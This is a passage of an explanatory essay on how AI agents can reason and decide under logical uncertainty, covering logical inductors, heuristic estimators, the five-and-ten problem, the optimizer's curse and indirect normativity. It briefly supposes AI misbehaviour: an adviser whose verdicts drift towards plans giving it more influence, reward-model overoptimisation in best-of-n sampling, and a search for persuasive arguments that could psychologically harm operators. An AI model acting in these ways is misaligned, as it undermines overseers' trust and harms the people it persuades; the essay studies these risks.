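A *trader* is a rule that looks at past and present prices and decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. It is *efficient* if the time it takes to choose its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. Let $T_i$ stand for its trades on day $i$, including the money it pays or receives. In a plausible world $\mathbb{W}$, its net worth after $n$ days is

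$$\mathbb{W}\left(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\right)$$

The trader *exploits* the market if, over all days and all worlds plausible at the time, this number never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the statement on day 10, the trader has risked at most \$5, and from then on it makes a certain profit of 50 cents every day. The reasoner therefore fails the criterion. It would pass this test only if its price rose towards \$1.

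Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is provable but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is. A trader who buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents has spent \$5. Once the process proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$", those shares are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would measure provability, so a statement that nobody can prove or refute would be worthless, along with its negation. Counting net worth in plausible worlds pushes the prices of the statement and its negation towards a total of \$1.

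### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. The program acts as a market maker for a growing set of traders and looks for prices at which the traders as a group cannot profit.

1. List all efficient traders, and let one more join each day.
2. Give each trader a budget, and shrink any trade that could make it lose more than that. The program runs a copy of the trader with every possible whole-dollar budget.
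3. Add all the trades together, giving trader number $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars a weight of $2^{-k-b}$.
4. Search for prices at which this combined trader would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whichever statements turn out to be true.

To see how the search works, suppose only two traders trade shares of $\phi$. At price $p$, one would buy $3(0.8-p)$ shares and the other $0.4-p$, where a negative number means selling.

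| Price of $\phi$ | Shares the first trader buys | Shares the second trader buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$0.50 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| \$0.70 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| \$0.90 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

At 70 cents the two traders' trades cancel out, so the combined trader neither gains nor loses. The price is an average of their opinions, weighted by how strongly each one bets. If the first trader lost so much that its budget allowed only a tenth of its usual trades, the balancing price would fall to about 49 cents. Traders with a good record therefore gain more influence over the price.

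A balancing price exists for every statement at once because traders must respond to prices continuously, without sudden jumps. Consider the statement "my price today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, no price would balance their trades. A continuous trader has to pass gradually from buying to selling, and somewhere in between it does neither. With many statements, the program looks for prices that satisfy

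$$\mathbb{P}(\phi)=\max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ \mathbb{P}(\phi)+T(\phi))\bigr)$$

where $T(\phi)$ is the number of shares of $\phi$ the combined trader would buy at those prices. At such prices, it buys only shares that already cost \$1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. A theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that such prices exist, and the program finds a close enough approximation by trying every possibility in turn.

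This works because the combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which is less than \$1 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings, while the weighted losses of all the others could never exceed \$2. The combined trader's winnings would then also be unlimited, which contradicts the \$1 limit.

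### A digit of pi and a pair of chutes

Suppose that each day we consider a new statement that a particular digit of pi is a 7. The digits are so far along that the deductive process takes a very long time to settle each statement. Each statement is either true or false, but as far as anyone can tell, about one in ten is true.

If the reasoner kept pricing these statements at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share, wait for the process to settle that digit, then sell another. For every ten digits, it would gain 15 cents nine times and lose 85 cents once, a profit of 50 cents. After 1,000 digits it would be about \$50 ahead, with never more than one bet open. If the price stayed at 5 cents, another trader could profit by buying. The prices of new statements must therefore approach 10 cents. When the process settles a digit, that statement's price goes to \$1 or zero.

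This result assumes that no efficient method can find digits that are more likely than others to be a 7. Suppose someone found a quick rule that split the digits into two halves, and 20% of the digits in the first half were 7s while none in the second were. A trader who used the rule could exploit a price of 10 cents, so prices would have to move to 20 cents for the first half and zero for the second. The right probability therefore depends on which patterns a reasoner has time to detect.

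Now suppose that each day brings the blueprint of a new ball machine. One share pays \$1 if the ball comes out on the left, and another pays \$1 if it comes out on the right, so exactly one of them will pay. If the prices are 60 and 55 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for \$1.15 and later pay out \$1, making 15 cents. If the prices are 50 and 40 cents, the trader can buy both for 90 cents and later collect \$1. Neither trade requires an opinion about where the ball goes. The criterion therefore forces the two prices to approach a total of \$1 as the days pass, long before anyone traces the machines.

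Other traders determine how that dollar is split. One trader might notice that machines with an odd number of levers usually send the ball left, and push the prices for such machines to 80 and 20 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities also come to respect more complicated relationships. If exactly three of seven statements are true, their probabilities come to add up to 3. If each statement in one series implies a matching statement in another, the second statement's probability comes to be at least as high as the first's. The reasoner thus learns to follow the rule that made standard probability unusable.

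### What a logical inductor learns

The probability of each statement converges, because if its price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 50, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever, making at least 10 cents each time. The final probabilities are coherent in Gaifman's sense, and they are 1 for provable statements, 0 for refutable ones and strictly in between for all others. A program can compute the prices for any given day but not the final ones.

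The more useful results concern *timely learning*. Suppose a quick method produces an endless series of theorems, of which the first takes one day to prove, the second ten days, the third 100 and so on. As $n$ grows, the probability a logical inductor gives the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches 1, although the proof may be centuries away. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

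A similar result shows a limit to what a logical inductor can learn. A slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every input, even though no proof covers all inputs at once. The inductor learns to expect that each new output will be 0, 1 or 2. But it never becomes certain that this holds for all inputs, because being computable requires giving up certainty about unprovable generalisations.

Logical inductors are also *calibrated*, within limits. Among the statements in a series that they consider about 80% likely, about 80% turn out to be true, as long as that share settles. It may never settle if statements are true or false in large groups. Suppose the statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and a separate, unpredictable digit of pi decides whether each group is all true or all false. A probability of 50% is right for every statement. But if the group of 1,000 is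 true, at least 90% of the statements up to that point are true, and if the group of 10,000 is then false, the share falls to 10% or less. The reasoner therefore looks far too cautious and then far too confident, although it made no avoidable mistake.

Gasarch's record is a small example of this problem. He counts one success in four favourite assumptions about hard problems, because the Unique Games Conjecture turned out to be true and the other three turned out to be false. One algorithm refuted both the 3SUM and the APSP assumption, so those two failures are hardly separate evidence of poor judgement.

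### No guarantee for any particular day

All these results describe what happens in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its probabilities on day 23 are set to zero, and the same holds for any finite number of days. If the adviser on the unfamiliar disease has to answer on day 23, the criterion alone guarantees nothing about the answer.

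No program can compute, for every provable statement, how long to wait until its probability stays close to 1. Suppose a program could name a day after which a provable statement's probability would stay above any chosen level below 1. People could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether the probability was below some chosen level after the day named for that level. One of the two searches would always succeed, because an unprovable statement's probability stays away from 1. But logicians have shown that no program can decide what is provable in arithmetic.

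The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it simulates an ever-growing list of traders and finds prices by brute force. It cannot focus on a question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues never meant it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Nobody can run that method, but researchers can use it as an ideal for judging methods they can run.

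The reliance on long series is a serious weakness in unprecedented situations. The price of a distant digit becomes sensible because traders have already won and lost money on many earlier digits. With a new kind of question, there are no earlier answers of the same kind to reward the traders who would handle it well. Some traders may have learned patterns that still apply, but the criterion doesn't guarantee that they will have enough influence when the first such question comes up.

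### Estimating what a program will do

Some later work applies the idea of inexploitable bets to agents. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops the assumption of logical omniscience for agents that face a series of decisions, including bets on distant digits of pi and games against other agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical inductors when programs can read each other's code. A simple program might cooperate only if it can prove within a time limit that the other will cooperate too. A logical inductor could put a probability on the other's cooperation before the search for a proof finishes.

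A different line of research tries to estimate a quantity from the structure of the calculation that produces it. Paul Christiano and colleagues asked in 2022 whether anyone could make such *heuristic arguments* precise. These arguments are weaker than proofs, and new considerations can overturn them. Suppose a program raises a false alarm only when two checks fail, and the checks fail on 1% and 2% of inputs. Without any reason to think the failures are connected, a natural estimate is

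$$0.01\times 0.02=0.0002$$

or one input in 5,000. If someone then notices that both checks read the same faulty sensor, the estimate should rise, perhaps to as much as 1%. A *heuristic estimator* would be a general procedure that takes a calculation and a list of such arguments and returns a best estimate.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts this with logical induction. A logical inductor reasons inductively, giving more weight to methods that have done well so far, while a heuristic estimator is supposed to reason deductively about the particular calculation it is given. This could make it more useful in a situation without precedent, because an argument from a program's structure needs no record of similar programs. But the approach rests on a *no-coincidence principle*, which says that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument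 that adequately explains it. If some facts about a network have no short explanation, the estimator may miss them.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, has applied the approach to neural networks. The usual way to find a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. The alternative is to calculate how the spread of inputs changes as it passes through each layer. Consider a single unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is

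$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.399$$

and a short calculation gives this without a single sample. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06, and reducing that error to 0.006 would take 10,000 inputs.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends such calculations to whole networks with many units in each layer, and finds in theory and in experiments that they are much more efficient than sampling. The method could be most valuable for rare events. If a model does something disastrous on one input in ten million, a developer who tests a million random inputs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A calculation based on the network's structure might reveal the risk without needing an example of the failure.

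So far the result covers untrained networks with random weights. We usually have little reason to expect one unit's errors in such a network to correlate with another's, so treating them as unconnected works well. Training creates connections between units, which give a model its abilities and values. Eric Neyman and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that a calculation from a network's structure can always do at least as well as any other estimation method. If that holds for trained networks, developers could estimate how often a model would misbehave on a described range of inputs without running it on them. They would still have to describe the range and define misbehaviour for cases nobody has encountered.

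## Choosing actions whose consequences cannot be worked out

A reasoner with sensible probabilities for things it cannot work out still has to decide what to do. Standard decision theory tells an agent to choose the action $a$ with the highest expected utility. Let $w$ range over the ways the world might be, let $o(a,w)$ be the outcome of $a$ in world $w$, and let $U$ be the agent's utility function. Then

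$$EU(a)=\sum_w P(w)\,U\bigl(\underbrace{o(a,w)}_{\text{too long to compute}}\bigr)$$

The probabilities $P(w)$ represent empirical uncertainty. The formula does not represent uncertainty about $o(a,w)$, because it assumes that an agent who knows the action and the world also knows the outcome. This assumption fails for the adviser on the unfamiliar disease, which can't finish the simulation in time.

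The obvious repair is to put logical probabilities in place of the missing outcome. If $\mathbb{P}_n$ stands for the agent's probabilities after $n$ steps of thinking, its estimate becomes

$$\widehat{EU}_n(a)=\sum_w P(w)\sum_o \mathbb{P}_n\bigl(o(a,w)=o\bigr)\,U(o)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disease has a 60% chance of spreading slowly and a 40% chance of spreading fast. The adviser has simulated slow spread and found that closing schools would save 1,000 lives. It has no result yet for fast spread, but it thinks there is a 75% chance that the simulation would show 2,000 lives saved and a 25% chance that it would show 10,000, an average of 4,000. It therefore estimates that closing schools would save $0.6\times1{,}000+0.4\times4{,}000=2{,}200$ lives.

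Oesterheld and colleagues give a simpler example. One option pays the $10^{100}$th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard theory, the agent can choose only by calculating the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. If the agent instead assigns a logical probability of one half to the digit being 1, the first option has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent takes the 0.6.

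The repaired formula loses some of the original's consistency. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that estimates made with limited computing cannot be expected to follow the laws of probability. An agent may therefore value the same plan differently under two descriptions until it notices that they are equivalent.

### Five dollars or ten

Both formulas assume that an agent can ask what would follow from each of its actions. This can go wrong if the agent can reason about its own program. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent chooses between a \$5 note and a \$10 note and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own program and the program that pays it. It searches for a proof that taking the \$5 leads to one amount and taking the \$10 leads to a smaller one. If it finds such a proof it takes the \$5, and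 otherwise it takes the \$10. This looks foolproof, but an agent that searches for long enough always takes the \$5:

1. Let $S$ be the statement "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets nothing".
2. Suppose a proof of $S$ exists. The agent will find it and take the \$5.
3. The agent then gets \$5, so the first half of $S$ is true. The second half is true as well, because logic counts "if X then Y" as true whenever X is false, and the agent does not take the \$10.
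4. A proof of $S$ would therefore make $S$ true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
6. So a proof of $S$ exists, and the agent finds it and takes the \$5.

The agent makes no logical mistake, and more thinking would not help it. The statement that the \$10 is worthless is true only because the agent never takes the \$10.

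The problem remains when an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that estimates the payment for each action with a logical inductor, the inexploitable reasoner from the previous section. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that the payment would be zero if the agent took the \$10. The bet is void if the agent takes the \$5. Because the trader has enough money to set the agent's estimate, the agent takes the \$5 every time and the trader never loses money. A commenter replied that a logical inductor would get this example right if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved, since the true payments are easy to prove. That doesn't help an agent that can't prove what its actions lead to, as is usual in unfamiliar situations.

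One repair for the proof-based agent is the *chicken rule*, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. An agent whose proofs are reliable can then never prove in advance that it will leave the \$10, which prevents the circular reasoning. Another repair replaces the search for a single proof with a search through all of them, using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops. Real agents have to stop searching at some point. In the discussion *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, one participant points out that the problem returns if the agent stops at the first proof it finds, and that nobody knows whether it returns if the agent searches all proofs up to some length.

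A little uncertainty about one's own behaviour is not enough either. *Embedded Agency* imagines an agent that almost always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would then be insane. If it goes left for that reason, its reasoning is faulty.

*Exploration*, in which the agent acts at random in a small share of its decisions, works better. The trader's bets about the \$10 are then sometimes settled, and the trader loses money, so Garrabrant's agent learns to take the \$10 nearly always. But an agent that explores in 1% of 10,000 decisions acts at random 100 times, and one of those actions may do irreversible harm. Random actions can also have different consequences from deliberate ones. A security guard who stole once at random might get away with it and learn that stealing is profitable, even though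 someone whose character made theft likely would never get the job.

The practical lesson of the \$10 example is that a system that wrongly rates an unfamiliar option as terrible will never choose it, and so will never get the experience that would correct the rating. People have no trouble taking the \$10, and *Embedded Agency* does not predict that future AI systems will turn it down.

### When to stop thinking

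The estimate $\widehat{EU}_n$ depends on $n$, so an agent also has to choose how long to think. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each piece of thinking as an action with a cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation*. For a computation $c$ and a state of belief $b$,

$$\text{VOC}(c,b)=\text{expected improvement in the decision}-\text{cost of the thinking}$$

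where the agent goes on to think as well as possible after $c$. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

Suppose the adviser knows that a familiar policy is worth 10, and thinks a new one is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0. If it decides now, it picks the familiar policy and gets 10. If it first runs a simulation that reveals the new policy's worth, it gets 16 half the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 13, which is 3 more than deciding now. If each day of delay reduces that gain by 1, a two-day simulation is worth running but a four-day one is not. If the new policy could only be worth 7 or 9, the simulation would not help, because the adviser would choose the familiar policy either way.

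To use this definition, the adviser must estimate what the simulation might show without running it. That estimate takes time, so the adviser must first decide whether to make it, and that decision takes time too. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) concludes from this regress that perfect reasoning about what to think about will often do worse than no such reasoning, because it takes so much time, but that some imperfect reasoning of this kind can do better than either.

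Programs therefore use shortcuts. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes one that values each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This takes little computing but leaves out the value of any computations that could follow. If the first day of a two-day simulation reveals nothing by itself, the shortcut gives that day no value, and the adviser never starts the simulation.

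The designers can also end the regress by doing the optimising themselves. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and colleagues call a program *boundedly optimal* if it does best among all the programs a given machine can run. Such a program runs without calculating whether its time would be better spent on a different computation. But the designers optimise it for the situations they have in mind, so a program that is boundedly optimal for ordinary outbreaks might handle an unprecedented disease poorly.

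Some current models are poor at deciding what to think about. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with visible point values and one limit on reasoning shared across each exam. The models largely worked through the questions in the order they appeared. A question's point value had almost no effect on how much effort they spent on it, with an average correlation of at most 0.11. The five smaller open models seriously attempted 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but they still didn't favour the questions worth most.

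This weakness looks fixable. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave agents built on three leading models an explicit step for choosing what to work on, and their performance improved in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models have information about when to stop, but that the usual way of generating their text hides it.

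### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

When the agent stops thinking, its estimates of how good each plan is are still imperfect, and the plan with the highest estimate will tend to be overrated. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law described earlier. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave it its more common name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose all the plans are truly worth 0 and each estimate has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation that the best-looking of three plans will seem to be worth about 0.85, and the best-looking of 30 about 2. This can happen even when the agent's goal is exactly right, unlike in the earlier cases, where searching for extreme outcomes exposed a wrong goal.

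The effect is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose there are 90 familiar plans whose estimates have a typical error of 0.2 and ten novel plans whose estimates have a typical error of 1. All 100 plans are truly worth 0, and the errors are independent and follow bell curves. On average, the best-looking familiar plan will seem worth about 0.5 and the best-looking novel plan about 1.5. A novel plan will have the highest estimate about 97% of the time, although only a tenth of the plans are novel. Even if every novel plan were harmful, with a true value of −0.5, one of them would still have the highest estimate about 82% of the time.

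The standard cure is to discount each estimate according to its reliability. If $V$ is the estimate, $\mu$ is what the agent would have expected before making it, $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the spread of true values and $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the typical error, the corrected estimate is

$$\alpha V+(1-\alpha)\mu,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_{\text{error}}/\sigma_{\text{true}})^2}$$

Suppose the agent expects plans to be worth 0 on average, with a spread of 0.5. It should then multiply its estimates for familiar plans by 0.86 and its estimates for novel plans by 0.2. The table compares this agent with one that wrongly believes its estimates are as accurate for novel plans as for familiar ones.

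| Correction | Best familiar plan seems worth | Best novel plan seems worth | A novel plan wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 1.54 | 97% |
| Assumes an error of 0.2 for every plan | 0.43 | 1.33 | 97% |
| Uses the true errors | 0.43 | 0.31 | 19% |

The middle row shows why knowing the errors matters. An agent that applies the same discount to every plan lowers all its estimates but never changes its choice.

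titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 post on choosing charities, ran a similar simulation with 15 well-studied projects and 15 speculative ones, whose estimates had four times the error. Here the projects did differ in value, but the speculative ones were no better on average. Choosing the highest estimate led to a speculative project 93% of the time, and usually this was the wrong choice. Ignoring speculative projects altogether saved nearly twice as many lives, and the proper discount did slightly better still. But titotal adds that in practice nobody observes the spread of true values or errors directly. Errors may also be correlated, or very large ones may be more common than a bell curve implies.

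According to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), a model can be accurate, stable and calibrated and still predict gains that come only from this effect. An estimator may be right on average across all 100 plans and badly wrong about the one selected. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the point to AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that measure well. If a change makes the system worse by 1 and the measurement has a typical error of 1, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the system will overrate the change by about 1.5 on average.

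The same thing happens when a language model writes many answers and a reward model picks the best. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small model write up to 512 answers to each question in a set of school maths problems. Accuracy rose to 79.3% as the number of answers grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512, because the reward model increasingly picked unusual answers that it scored too highly. The researchers then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions were poor on unusual answers, so they lowered the scores of answers with large prediction errors. With this correction, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 answers. They also tested the correction on a very different set of reasoning problems, with the second network still trained only on school maths. It raised final accuracy from 1.7%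 to 11.0%, well below the 18.5% it reached with fewer answers.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in real sets of answers from several fields and found that they were rare and occurred only in code generation. As with Goodhart's law, the damage depends on how common very large errors are, and an agent has little evidence of how common they are for kinds of plan it has never tried.

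### Trusting calculations nobody can check

An agent could learn how unreliable its estimates are by comparing them with the right answers. For logical questions, finding the right answer means finishing the calculation, so the agent can check its estimates only on calculations short enough to run. For longer ones, it has to rely on what AI researchers call *transfer learning* and hope that what it learned on one kind of task will carry over to another.

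Some hard questions don't require this trust. If a system solves a puzzle with a million conditions, a simple program can check every condition, and nobody needs to know how the system found the solution. Developers can also do without this trust when they could check any answer but not all of them. They can check a random 1%, and a system that doesn't know which answers they will choose has to do well on all of them.

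Neither method works if some answers cannot be checked. Suppose developers want to predict what a person would conclude after thinking about a question for ten weeks, but can only pay people to think for two. They can test the predictor only on thinking times of up to two weeks. The adviser's estimates have the same problem. Suppose there are two ways to estimate its simulation's output, and one ignores how immunity slowly fades. The estimates might agree to within 1% on simulated outbreaks of 30 days but differ by a factor of ten on outbreaks of five years. If only the short simulations are feasible, running more of them will not reveal which estimator is better.

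This is the same structure as a proxy goal that matches the intended goal throughout training, with estimates in place of goals. It also limits how well an agent can correct for the optimiser's curse. An agent that measured its typical error on short calculations would get 0.2, apply that figure to the novel plans as well, and get the results in the middle row of the table. Many reasoning methods that work on short problems may well work on long ones, but the agent would need some reason to think so other than its record on the short ones.

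### Learning which promises to believe

Oesterheld and colleagues set a standard that an agent can meet without knowing the consequences of its actions, which they call *bounded inductive rationality*. It concerns a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option, states the reward it expects, between 0 and 1, and then sees the reward for that option only. It also has a large set of *hypotheses*, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

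1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises grows without limit.

The agent may therefore ignore an attractive promise only if it has repeatedly caught that hypothesis promising too much.

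An auction meets both conditions. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a fixed payment or a reward equal to a new, distant binary digit of pi. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the digit loses 0.4 per test on average, so it would use up 2 units of money in about five tests. One that promises 0.49 makes a small profit on average and can keep bidding. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances that give it unlimited further chances to bid, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. Over time, the agent learns to take the fixed payment when it is above 0.5 and the digit when it is below.

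Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can quickly identify an option whose reward is at least some amount in each round, its average reward will eventually be at least that high. The same holds for an option with a known average reward, if nothing with the agent's computing power can predict when the reward will be higher or lower. This solves the five-and-ten problem for an agent that faces it repeatedly. If the \$5 counts as a reward of 0.5 and the \$10 as 1, the hypothesis "take the \$10 and expect 1" is correct every time the agent tests it, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent ends up taking the \$10 in almost every round, without having to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

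Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because they can settle on many other patterns of play.

The guarantees apply only in the long run. An agent that meets the standard may bet foolishly on its first thousand digits of pi. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to spend a fixed amount of computing time, such as ten hours, on whatever problem it is given. The condition on estimates also concerns the average over all rounds, so an agent could overestimate every novel plan and still satisfy it if novel plans became rare enough.

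Testing is a more serious problem in unprecedented situations. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for a disastrous action, the agent has to take that action repeatedly to discredit the hypothesis. This is harmless in the theory, where the worst possible reward is 0 and the agent always gets another round, but the adviser might not get one after a mistaken policy on a deadly disease.

### Whether capable systems need the theory

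Developers have built very capable systems without solving these problems. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had to choose among a vast number of lines of argument without knowing where they led, and nobody had to solve the five-and-ten problem to build it. One could conclude that good decisions under logical uncertainty come from training and don't require a theory.

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, largely accepts the premise. It notes that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without understanding any of this. Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers who lack the right basic concepts will be unable to analyse their systems or be confident in how those systems will behave, and will have to rely on trial and error. They are not trying to prevent a particular failure, such as taking the wrong banknote.

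The objection seems right about ability in fields such as mathematics, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect. Trial and error works badly for an unprecedented decision that allows only one attempt, so understanding would be most valuable there. So far, though, the theories are little help with such decisions. Bounded inductive rationality and logical induction both allow any finite number of mistakes, so a government could not use either to decide whether to trust the adviser's first recommendation.

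## When an agent has not yet worked out what its values imply

In the previous section, the adviser on the unfamiliar disease wanted to save lives and had trouble only with predicting how many each policy would save. It may be equally unsure what its own values recommend. This can happen for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

1. The adviser may not know which values are right. Suppose the government asks it to distribute a vaccine "fairly". The ministers all mean that people at the highest risk should come first, but the adviser thinks they might mean equal shares for every region. Data would settle this, and the adviser can get them by asking.
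2. It may know the rule but be unable to evaluate it. Suppose the ministers want whichever order of vaccinating 20 regions loses the fewest years of life. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible orders, and simulating a million of them per second would take about 77,000 years. Only more calculation, or a cleverer kind, would help.
3. There may be no settled answer. Suppose scientists develop a vaccine that spreads from person to person, so that it would reach people who refuse injections. Most people object to injecting anyone without consent, but many accept fluoride in drinking water, and nobody has decided which comparison matters more. Someone has to make a decision.

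An adviser that confuses these problems will seek the wrong kind of help. Asking the ministers for the best order of regions would add little, because they can't name it either. More computing time might never settle the question about consent, and an adviser that treated that question as a calculation would present its method's bias as a discovery. Often the adviser won't know which problem it has, because further thought might show that people's existing commitments do favour one comparison.

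### Goals that only a long calculation could reveal

Some proposals deliberately turn questions about values into calculations. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

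Under this proposal, a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It should act only where those wishes agree. Its designers would have to specify the process for finding those wishes, but would not need to write down the wishes in advance.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify such a goal exactly. The goal amounts to a program that would output the value of any outcome if run for an extremely long time. Christiano thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

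*Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good a person would judge it to be after idealised reflection. Let $R$ be the reflection process, and let $x$ stand for all the facts about the person who starts it. The utility of a world $w$ is then $R(x,w)$, and an agent that has thought for $n$ steps can estimate it as

$$\widehat U_n(w)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}_n\bigl[R(x,w)\bigr]$$

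The probabilities $P(x)$ represent empirical uncertainty about what the person is like now. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_n$ represents logical uncertainty about where the reflection would lead. This logical uncertainty would remain even if the agent had a perfect record of the person's brain.

An agent with such a goal can therefore change its recommendation without changing its values. Suppose the adviser's goal is to do whatever the public would favour after a year of informed debate. On Monday it thinks there is a 30% chance that the public would approve the self-spreading vaccine. On Tuesday it works through the replies that supporters and opponents would probably make to each other, and its estimate rises to 70%. It has collected no new data and its goal is the same, but it now supports a policy it opposed the day before. Someone who saw only the two recommendations might think its values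 had changed.

One way to tell the difference is to look for a pattern across many questions. If the adviser could foresee that its estimate would rise, it should already have raised the estimate, so rises and falls should roughly cancel out. If its verdicts kept moving towards plans that gave it more influence, that would suggest a bias in the calculation or a change in its values.

Yudkowsky calls uncertainty about what an extrapolated wish would be *spread*. A person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because of quantum randomness, unknown facts, or a calculation nobody can finish. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with someone who would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

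All three should make the AI more reluctant to act, and more reluctant to bring something about than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If the uncertainty gets too great, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

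These precautions make sense, but a single measure of spread doesn't show what would reduce it. Sometimes the adviser could reduce it by collecting more facts or calculating for longer, but when a wish depends on a choice humanity hasn't made, the spread will remain until humanity makes that choice. Yudkowsky does say the AI should leave options open in such cases.

No computer could simulate a year of debate among millions of people in full detail, so a system might take a shortcut and search for moral arguments that would bring its operators to a stable view. Soares warns that a powerful search for persuasive arguments might find ones that cause a psychotic breakdown or a religious conversion. The designers could restrict the search to valid arguments, but they would have to define "valid". They could not safely ask people to label the arguments, because people might label an invalid argument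 valid if it were persuasive enough. This is another extremal Goodhart failure, with persuasiveness as the proxy for validity.

### Is there an answer to calculate?

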